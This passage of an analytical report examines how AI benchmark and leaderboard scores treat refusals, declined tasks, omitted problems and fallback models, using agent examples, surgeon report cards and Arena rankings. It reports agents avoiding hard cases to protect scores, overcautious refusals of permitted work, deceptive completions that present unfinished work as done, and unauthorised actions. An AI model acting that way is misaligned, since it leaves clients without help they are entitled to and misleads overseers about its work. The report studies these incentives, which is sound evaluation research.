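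One way to divide the blame is to give the declined file to the same model version several times without AppealDesk's instructions. If the model usually writes the letter, the refusal belongs on AppealDesk's record. If it usually declines, the refusal belongs on the developer's record, and also on AppealDesk's if another model AppealDesk could have rented accepts the file. The test can't be run for a client who gave up at an intake form that excludes off-label drugs. Only AppealDesk should lose business over that form, since no one else chose it.

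## How a score counts the cases an agent declined

Dividing the blame between AppealDesk and its model's developer discourages avoidance only if the declined file lowers somebody's score. Most scores are averages, so this depends largely on which cases the average includes.

### One hundred requests, scored three ways

Suppose two agents receive the same 100 requests, 80 routine and 20 hard. Agent A attempts all 100, while Agent B declines 15 of the hard ones.

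| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests completed | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Hard requests attempted | 20 | 5 |
| Hard requests completed | 10 | 3 |
| Success on attempted requests | 86 of 100 = 86% | 79 of 85 = 92.9% |
| Success on all requests offered | 86 of 100 = 86% | 79 of 100 = 79% |

B leads if the score covers only attempted requests, and A leads if it covers every request offered. *Coverage*, the share of offered tasks that an agent attempts, connects the two scores:

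success on all offered = coverage × success on attempted.

B's coverage is 85%, and 85% of 92.9% is 79%. The coverage looks high because B took every routine request, but it is only 25% on hard requests.

An attempted-only score rewards an agent for declining any request with a lower chance of success than its current average, because attempting such requests tends to pull the average down. At 86%, A would gain by declining a request that it had an 80% chance of completing. Its average would then rise, and it would gain by declining even easier requests. B could raise its score from 92.9% to 95% by dropping its last five hard requests.

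Scoring all offers removes that incentive, but it also penalizes warranted refusals. If five of the requests B refused were to forge medical records, refusing them would lower its score. Taking those five out of the denominator gives B 79 out of 95, or 83%. Someone other than the agent's owner has to judge which refusals were warranted, or owners will say that all of them were.

*Difficulty adjustment* compares an agent's results with those expected for tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose a typical agent completes 95% of routine requests and 50% of hard ones. It would complete 76 + 10 = 86 of the requests A attempted, and A also completed 86. It would complete 76 + 2.5 = 78.5 of the requests B attempted, and B completed 79. The two agents are about level after adjustment, so B is neither rewarded nor penalized for avoiding hard requests. B turned away fifteen clients, but its adjusted score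 would be about the same if it had served them as well as a typical agent would.

The expected rates are usually based on other agents' results. If most agents take only the more promising hard requests and complete 60% of them, 60% becomes the expected rate for hard requests. A would then be expected to complete 88 of its requests, so its 86 looks slightly low, while B's 79 exactly matches its expected total. When avoidance is common, the adjustment can therefore penalize an agent that takes every request.

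### Surgeons with public death rates

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) asked in *Is More Information Better?* whether these report cards led surgeons to avoid the sickest patients.

They used insurance claims for elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, covering about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart-attack patients, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. A surgeon can turn down a bypass patient, but a heart attack is an emergency and nearly always leads to a hospital stay. The heart-attack claims therefore show what happened to a whole group who might have needed surgery, including those who didn't get it.

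The group of patients receiving bypass surgery in the two states became healthier. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, a sign of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart-attack patients showed no such fall. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had the operation but rose by 0.45 points, from a base of 33%, among all heart-attack patients. This rise is only marginally significant. The harm is clearer for heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, whose readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from a base of 9.4%.

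Results got worse for sicker patients, which is evidence that surgeons had not been attempting too many risky operations and that operating on fewer very sick people was not good medicine.

Adjusting for risk did not prevent the avoidance. Dranove and colleagues suggest this is because a surgeon knows things about a patient that the state's database doesn't, and can choose patients who will probably do better than their recorded risk. Agent B could do the same by picking the five most promising of the 20 hard requests. Luck also matters, because a hard request with a 50% success rate adds about five times as much variance to a score as a routine one with a 95% success rate. An agent that could lose its listing after one bad month therefore has a reason to avoid hard requests, even if the adjustment is fair on average.

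Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at patients who had surgery, and they attribute it to the healthier mix of patients. But their study covers two states and at most the first four years, and they accept that the long-run benefits could be large. They also found an immediate benefit, as more of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals.

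Later evidence supports the finding of avoidance more firmly than the finding about deaths. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* calls risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended effect. In a survey it describes, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient whose operation had no published death rate. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* looked at patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. Hospitals in states with public reporting gave these patients mechanical support less often, and more of them died in hospital, but the difference in deaths was not significant among those who had also had a heart attack.

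Dranove and colleagues think report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and there was no robust sign of avoidance there, although their report cards used cruder data. The equivalent for an AI agent is a score that covers every request it is offered, including those it declines.

### When the needed work looks suspicious

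The surgeons avoided operations that might fail, but the expert described in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) withholds work that would succeed, because doing it would make him look dishonest.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) uses a car mechanic as its example of an expert. Each motorist's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Motorists see what he did to earlier customers' cars but not whether the cars needed it. There is a small chance that he is a crook who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic cares about the customer's interests as well as his future business.

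Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −2, and that motorists initially see a 1% chance that the mechanic is a crook. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a crook replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. After seven replacements in a row, the probability is 56%. After eight it is 72%, above the two-thirds at which a visit stops being worthwhile.

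Now suppose the mechanic is honest, has replaced seven engines in a row, and finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing that engine would end his business. A tune-up would be bad for this customer but would prove that he is not the crook, who never does tune-ups. If he cares enough about future business, he does the tune-up.

The eighth motorist can foresee that an honest mechanic would do a tune-up and a crook would replace the engine, whatever the car needed, so the motorist stays away. Seven replacements in a row are therefore enough to end the business, and the mechanic faces the same temptation with the seventh car. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. A patient, honest mechanic ends up earning almost nothing, although he would have done well if nobody had suspected him.

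Ely and colleagues show that this can happen when customers are free to stay away and anything that would attract them could also be mistaken for a sign of a bad expert. Showing customers how the repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The result fails if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honesty. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided if everyone involved has long-run interests, which motorists who visit only once do not.

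AppealDesk could face a version of this problem. A service that files hopeless appeals to collect the fee will lose many of them, and so will an honest service that takes hard cases. If clients can't tell the two apart, the honest service has a reason to write letters only for easy cases. A hospital that sends a service cases every week can more easily learn which kind it is than a one-time client can.

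### Refusals that a filter removes

Researchers who test chat models for social bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing the scoring program can measure. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, checked what this step removes.

They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about interactions such as renting a room to the person. Others asked what a housing service or an employer should do. The filter removed 158 of the 720 responses, and 154 of those were confirmed refusals, all from Llama 3.1. On the prompts about what to do, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

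Kashif and colleagues then restored the refusals and scored them with seven instruments.

| Instrument | Refusals flagged as biased, in the two sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 1.6% and 3.3% |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100% and 100% |
| toxic-bert (trained classifier) | 0% and 0% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 14.3% and 8.8% |
| Mistral as judge | 1.6% and 0% |
| Gemma 3, 4.3 billion parameters, as judge | 85.7% and 69.2% |
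| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, as judge | 98.4% and 98.9% |

Four of the seven rated most or all of the refusals as clean. The two Gemma judges flagged most refusals, but they also flagged most ordinary answers. HurtLex flagged every refusal by accident, because its list contains the word "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

Restoring the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better. On the prompts about feelings, the Mistral judge flagged answers about North Koreans 5.0 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded. The ratio fell to 3.8 when they were included, because prompts about North Koreans were refused more often and the judge counted those refusals as unbiased replies.

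A better judge wouldn't solve this, because a judge that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that one group gets more refusals than another. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score. Refusals also need to be counted carefully. Their filter at first missed 20 of Llama's refusals because those replies had a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. That mistake alone lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

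The study can't show how common the problem is, because only one model refused anything, and it may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. The scoring problem is more general. A judge that rated AppealDesk's letters would never see the file AppealDesk declined, and if somebody added the refusal, the judge would probably see a polite message and find nothing wrong with it.

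### Refusals that count as failures

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI agents three runs at each of 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and counted every refused run as a failure. They also published the number of refusals, so readers can calculate the success rate on attempted runs.

| Model | Refused runs, of 117 | Success on all runs | Success on attempted runs |
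|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | No attempts |

If the scoring had excluded refused runs, Sol would have tied for first place based on 11 runs. DeepSeek's model, which refused nothing, would have dropped from second place to last place among the five models with a score.

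Neither of Sol's percentages is a good estimate of its skill. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol solved 87.2% of runs. Kassianik and colleagues warn that other things may have changed between the two dates, and Luna's score fell. Still, a rise as large as Sol's suggests that the refusals had hidden most of what it could do.

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on who is reading the score. A customer who needs these challenges solved would get nothing from Fable, so 0% is the right score for them. But that score would be badly misleading to someone estimating how dangerous the model is. Some of the refusals may also have been warranted, since a developer can't easily distinguish an exercise from an attack. Listing refusals in a separate column lets readers decide whether to include them in the denominator.

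### Problems that the tester leaves out

Sometimes the tester removes cases. Kassianik and colleagues kept six failed runs of another model, MiniMax M3, in the total even though errors in the provider's service caused the failures, because they wanted to measure the whole system a customer would use. OpenAI made a different choice when it launched GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT‑5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but the score covers only 477 of them. The page lists the other 23 and says in one place that their solutions "did not reliably pass" on OpenAI's infrastructure, and in another that the problems "could not run" there. These are slightly different faults, but both concern the testing equipment.

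OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports that all the company's runs used the same 477 problems, so a different denominator did not give GPT-5 an advantage over OpenAI's older models. Leaving out the other 23 problems could matter more in a comparison with a rival tested on all 500. A score of 74.9% on 477 problems means GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on the full set would have been between about 71%, if it had failed all 23, and about 76%, if it had solved them all.

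According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the faults and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omission could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

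This is poor evidence of hard-case avoidance. The tester chose the problems, gave a technical reason and published the list. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that human reviewers rated 196 of the 500 problems easy and 45 hard, so a sceptic could check whether the missing 23 were unusually hard. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

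### Scoring "I don't know"

In a test of factual knowledge, a model can decline a question by saying it doesn't know. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence is that developers optimize them to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, since adding a few separate tests for hallucination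 would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

The usual remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. That is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > k/(1 + k).

A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

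The same formula helps separate avoidance from prudence. If each failed request subtracts k points, agent A scores 86 − 14k and agent B scores 79 − 6k.

| Cost of a failure, k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 72 | 73 |
| 3 | 44 | 61 |

The two agents tie when k is 0.875. B's refusals are prudent if a failed attempt harms the client more than 0.875 times as much as a success helps, and they look like avoidance if it harms the client less. A client who loses an insurance appeal may lose little beyond the fee. If k is 0.1, an appeal is worth attempting above a 9% chance of success, so the client with a one-in-five chance should have got a letter. For an agent that edits a hospital's live records, a failure could easily do nine times as much harm as a success does good, in which case the agent should decline unless it is at least 90% sure of success.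 The penalty has to reflect the harm to the client, because a penalty based on the harm to the agent's owner would set the wrong threshold for everyone else.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty at 1. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects. Models answer without any tools, after an instruction to answer only when confident. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

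100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. They acknowledge this limitation but say that models rarely abstain so much in practice. The most reluctant model attempted 42% of the questions.

They also report a *hallucination rate*, which leaves the right answers out of the denominator:

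wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Every extra abstention lowers the rate, so a model that knows little can look good by declining often. Two models from the 2025 results show how large the effect can be.

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high reasoning) |
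|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 81% |
| Right answers per 1,000 questions | 160 | 390 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | about 218 | about 494 |
| Partly right or no answer, per 1,000 | about 622 | about 116 |

Haiku's hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's because it answered far fewer questions. If partly right answers are set aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, so somebody who received an answer from either model was about equally likely to be misled. Haiku also gave less than half as many right answers as GPT-5. Declining often can still be a sensible design. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such a model with a search tool, which can look up what the model doesn't know.

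When two models have the same accuracy, the one that abstains more is better. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama described 30% wrongly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined when Gemma guessed. These error rates are shares of all questions, so they aren't comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates, though both are called hallucination rates. In the same test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained so much that they became less useful, each declining about half the questions.

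The AA-Omniscience formula would favor agent B even more, although A completed seven more requests. If failures count as wrong answers and refusals as abstentions, A's hallucination rate is 100%, because it failed 14 requests and declined none. B failed 6 and declined 15, so its rate is 6 out of 21, or 29%.

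## Arena rankings and public leaderboards

Visitors choose the tasks on Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, whereas researchers chose them in most of the tests described so far. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard way to compare models, with great influence on the press, the industry and universities. A high rank brings a developer attention and customers, so developers have reason to care how Arena treats refusals and to keep weak results off it.

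### Blind pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote the answers.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each model has a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

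P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a score of 1,300 should beat one with 1,200 about 64% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is 0.64. Arena calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Averaging each model's wins would be easier, but Singh and colleagues point out that it would ignore how strong the opponents were.

The visitor writes the prompt and Arena picks the models, so a model cannot choose its cases. It can refuse a prompt, but the visitor votes on the refusal like any other answer. Refused prompts therefore still count toward its score, whereas many of the scores in the previous section left out declined cases.

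The pairing also adjusts for difficulty. Both models get the same prompt, so neither gains from a run of easy ones, and nobody has to estimate how often a typical model would succeed. The adjustment fails when both models avoid the case. If both decline to write the off-label appeal, the client will probably call it a tie or leave without voting, and neither model's rating will fall much.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove some prompts before Arena calculates its rankings. They cover repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and requests for images sent to models that only write text. The last filter removes cases where the model could only decline. This leaves the organiser to decide which refusals to excuse, which is safer than letting the developer decide.

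### What a refusal costs in votes

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how refusals fare in these votes. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The classifier separates ethical refusals, in which the model objects to the request, from technical ones, in which it lacks an ability or information.

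| Type of answer | Votes won | Votes won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win well under half the time because many votes are ties. Refusals win slightly more often overall than against normal answers, because some are paired with another refusal.

Each refusal is expensive, but a few of them barely change the average. A model that normally wins 36% of its votes and ethically refuses 5% of prompts would win

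0.95 × 36% + 0.05 × 8% = 34.6%.

If all the missing wins become losses, the rating falls by about 10 points on Arena's scale. AppealDesk's refusal would more likely count as technical, and refusing 5% of prompts that way would lower the average only to 35%.

Those calculations assume that the model would have done as well as usual on the prompts it refused. A developer considering whether to train a model to decline its weakest cases would instead compare a refusal with a weak attempt. On Pasch's figures, a technical refusal does better than an attempt only when the attempt would win less than about 16% of the time. Developers therefore have much less incentive to train models to decline than they would under a score that counts only attempted prompts. The threshold is rough, because the prompts that models refused in Pasch's data may have differed from the rest.

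A ranking restricted to hard prompts would show avoidance of hard cases more clearly. Arena introduced such a ranking, Arena Expert, in November 2025. It covers the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. If a model sees 1,000 prompts, 55 of them expert ones, and declines 50 of those 55 for technical reasons, its overall win rate falls from 36% to 35%, which few people would notice. Its win rate on the expert prompts falls to about 18%.

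Voters also penalize warranted refusals. Someone who asks for a forged medical record will presumably prefer a response that offers one to a refusal. Pasch found that the penalty was milder when the prompt was plainly sensitive, for example about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. But a penalty remained, so a developer that cared only about its rank would train its model to refuse fewer requests of every kind. Developers have long since replaced the models in these comparisons, so the penalty may be larger or smaller today.

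Voters cannot punish avoidance they don't notice. A fluent appeal letter that never mentions the policy's exclusion might well win its vote. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines people's preferences with the accuracy of the models' claims. Arena labelled more than two million claims for this ranking and gives accuracy a default weight of 25%. A model that declined everything would make no false claims, but it could not reach the top because preference has most of the weight. The new ranking does less to penalize the appeal letter, since every claim in it may be true.

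### Testing many variants and publishing one

Developers can avoid bad results even when their models can't. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so a developer can test twenty models and release the best one without having to reveal how the other nineteen did.

Singh and colleagues examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before the release of Llama 4. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score, and that only a few large companies knew they could do this. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

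Arena replied that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It estimated that the gain from selection was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A gain of 11 points raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51.6%.

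A rough calculation supports that number for variants that are equally good. With 3,000 votes, chance alone typically moves a score by five or six points. The luckiest of 50 identical models will, on average, exceed its true score by about 2.25 times that amount, or 11 to 14 points. That luck doesn't carry over to new votes after release, so the excess fades.

Variants are seldom equally good, however. If their true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average variant, and more votes won't remove that lead. Arena says this is how the system should work, because it helps developers find and release their best model. That is right if the variant that wins votes is also better for users. Singh and colleagues suspect that developers are partly learning what Arena's voters like. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena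 data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain among human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment makes it plausible that a company with more Arena data can tune a model to the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data.

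Hidden testing does more harm to someone judging a developer than to a customer renting a model. The customer wants to know how that version performs, and the 26 Meta variants that lost never served anyone, so discarding them is more like throwing away drafts than turning away clients. But to someone judging the developer, a company that needed 27 attempts looks the same as one that needed a single attempt.

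*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that 205 of the 243 public models had silently stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had removed them itself, in many cases without telling the provider, so this was not a case of developers hiding poor results. Of the silently removed models, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. The removals still weaken the ranking, because Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only if models face enough common opponents under similar conditions, and a model removed a year ago never faced this year's prompts. Since August 2025 Arena has included old votes involving retired models in the totals it displays, and it says it was already using those votes to estimate the remaining models' scores.

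### Llama 4 Maverick and the current rules

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. After complaints, Arena tested the downloadable model, which ranked around 32nd.

This is a worse problem than lucky selection, because the record belonged to a model customers couldn't get. Singh and colleagues noted at the time that the ranked model was not guaranteed to be the one behind the public API. A registered agent name has the same weakness when its owner swaps the model behind it.

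Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy requires a developer that wants a score published at an early release on Arena to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer also has to keep the model publicly available for at least 30 days. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a provider choose the system prompt for a public model's test, but the later version omits the sentence allowing this.

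On private testing, Arena has accepted less of what its critics asked for.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | A provider can withdraw an unreleased model, and only the provider receives the results |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers can test several variants, subject to the system's constraints |
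| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model that is no longer public, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better rivals |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |

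To address selection, Arena labels the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena had first planned to apply this rule only to companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule corrects well for luck but doesn't address the unpublished scores.

Once testing of a public model has begun, neither the provider nor Arena can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the result. A developer can therefore keep a bad result off the record only if the model is unreleased or the developer withdraws it. This seems reasonable if the purpose is to inform customers, but it would be less so if Arena's scores were meant to show how often a developer's attempts go wrong.

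A model's public record can restart even when its name stays the same. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

### Rankings of agents

A vote between two answers suits a chat, but an agent may work for an hour and change dozens of files. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which gives each user a single agent and measures how the work goes. Arena assigns the model at random at the start of the session and does not tell the user its name.

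Random assignment controls for task difficulty, as pairing does in chat. Every model receives a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. Arena calls the method causal tracing. For each signal, it compares the average outcome in a model's sessions with the average across all models, giving recent sessions more weight. If users confirm success in 60% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 52%, that model's effect is plus 8 percentage points.

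Unlike AppealDesk, which can filter its intake with a web form, the agent cannot choose which tasks it receives under this arrangement. It can avoid a task only by refusing or giving up after the task arrives, and each of the four current signals treats that differently.

| Signal | What Arena measures | When the agent declines or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for each task | It hurts the score if the user clicks disapprove |
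| Praise vs Complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise or more explicit complaint | It hurts the score if the user complains |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's replies satisfy the user, with repeated corrections weighing more | It hurts the score if the user rejects the reply |
| Bash Reliability | How many of the agent's commands fail through its own fault | An agent that stops early has fewer chances to make a mistake |

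Three of the four depend on a reaction from the user. A user whose agent declines a task may click disapprove or just close the window. Arena's help page defines Task Completion by the last explicit verdict, but does not specify whether a task without a verdict is excluded or counted as a failure.

How a leaderboard treats tasks without user feedback could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent attempts all 100 of its tasks and completes 66, while another attempts 80, completes 60 and declines 20. Every user whose task was attempted clicks approve or disapprove. Of the 20 users the second agent turned away, five click disapprove and fifteen leave without clicking. If the leaderboard drops tasks without feedback, the second agent scores 60 out of 85, or 71%, and beats the first agent's 66%. If it counts them as failures, the second agent scores 60%. Counting them all as failures would also be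 unfair, since plenty of satisfied users leave without clicking anything.

Arena's original Bash Recovery signal counted how many more commands an agent needed to recover from a command-line mistake, and added a penalty if the agent gave up. In October 2026 Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. Arena had good reasons for the change, because the old signal gave no credit to a model that made no mistakes and counted any later command that worked as a recovery, even an unrelated one. But the published description of the new score mentions no penalty for giving up. An agent can get a perfect score by running three simple commands and stopping, while continuing to work on a broken program adds failures to its record.

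A September change to Steerability went in the opposite direction. The old version measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to do well. The new version covers every turn that can be scored, including those that needed no correction, so an unhelpful first reply can now count against the agent.

The headline index averages the four signals equally, so completing tasks isn't enough to lead it. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers 69 models and just over a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Task Completion, but its scores on the other signals put it 107 points ahead overall. A client with a difficult case would do better to look at Task Completion, ideally for hard tasks only.

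Arena's Alignment Index counts three kinds of misconduct in agent sessions. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user requested or permitted. A false attribution attributes to the user something that the evidence contradicts. A deceptive completion is a false claim to have finished a task.

Arena's count of deceptive completions captures an important form of hard-case avoidance. In its first analysis of agent sessions, Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a request and, when they fall short, typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, they present incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls bluffing. If an agent skipped the exclusion in AppealDesk's file and said the letter dealt with every objection, Arena would count that as a deceptive completion.

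Open refusal doesn't add to any of the three counts. An agent that refused every request would take no unauthorised actions and never claim that unfinished work was done, so it could have a spotless record while helping nobody. This is acceptable in an index of honesty and restraint, because penalising refusal would also push agents towards unauthorised actions. But customers should read the Alignment Index together with a measure of completed work. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and the first two are also in the top fifteen on the Coding Index, so a high score on the Alignment Index evidently doesn't depend on doing little.

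### Scores earned with a fallback model

A service can also avoid a case by passing it to another model. Anthropic's classifiers diverted some of Claude Fable 5's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback. Testers therefore had to decide which model's answers to count.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that had tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release, counted answers from both Fable 5 and its fallback model as Fable 5's. The combined score on the firm's Intelligence Index was 64.9, about 5 points ahead of any other company's model. The firm recorded a fallback in 8% of tasks and Anthropic reported one in under 5% of sessions, but a test full of graduate-level science sets off a biology filter more often than ordinary use does. On GDPval-AA, the firm's test of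 office and professional work, only 2% of tasks involved a fallback.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% but fell back on the older Opus 4.8 for 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have been ahead with 49%. Fable 5's lead on the overall index is less secure. If Opus 4.8 got about 60% of the diverted tasks right, counting those tasks as failures would erase its roughly 5-point lead over the nearest competitor. This is only an estimate, because the index combines ten tests with different weights.

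*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another testing firm, Vals AI, published scores both ways, counting the fallback's answers and counting every refusal as a failure. The choice made little difference to the firm's overall index, which was 75.14% by the first method and 74.92% by the second. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also describes Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks on which Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of cases. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. The testers had to search the logs to tell the two groups apart, because nothing in the agent's answers showed the switch.

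As with the hacking challenges, the right score depends on the reader. The combined score suits a biologist who uses Anthropic's app, and the strict score suits a company that calls the API without the fallback. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability.

Anthropic diverted requests because they looked dangerous, but the same arrangement could hide the diversion of hard ones. Suppose a cheap model completes 72 of 90 routine tasks and would complete 2 of 10 hard ones. Its developer has it pass the hard tasks to an expensive model, which completes 7. If a ranking credits all the work to the cheap model, it scores 79%, when it would have scored 74% on its own. The clients benefit because more of the hard tasks succeed. But another deployer that rents the cheap model without the fallback will get worse results, and couldn't have known this from the score.

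Cost can show some of this. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Humanity's Last Exam with Fable 5, including the fallback, which was the most it had recorded for any model. It has continued to report fallback use, and when it tested Fable 5.1 in September, it found that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output. That figure is a share of text rather than of tasks, so it can't show whether Anthropic's filters had become less strict.

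Arena's agent rankings have a small version of the same problem. A session normally keeps one model throughout, but if a response seems likely to fail and leave the session broken, Arena may switch to another model so the user can continue. The user then gets the work done and may click approve. Arena's help page explains the switch but not which model gets the credit.

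## Recording rules that would make avoidance costly

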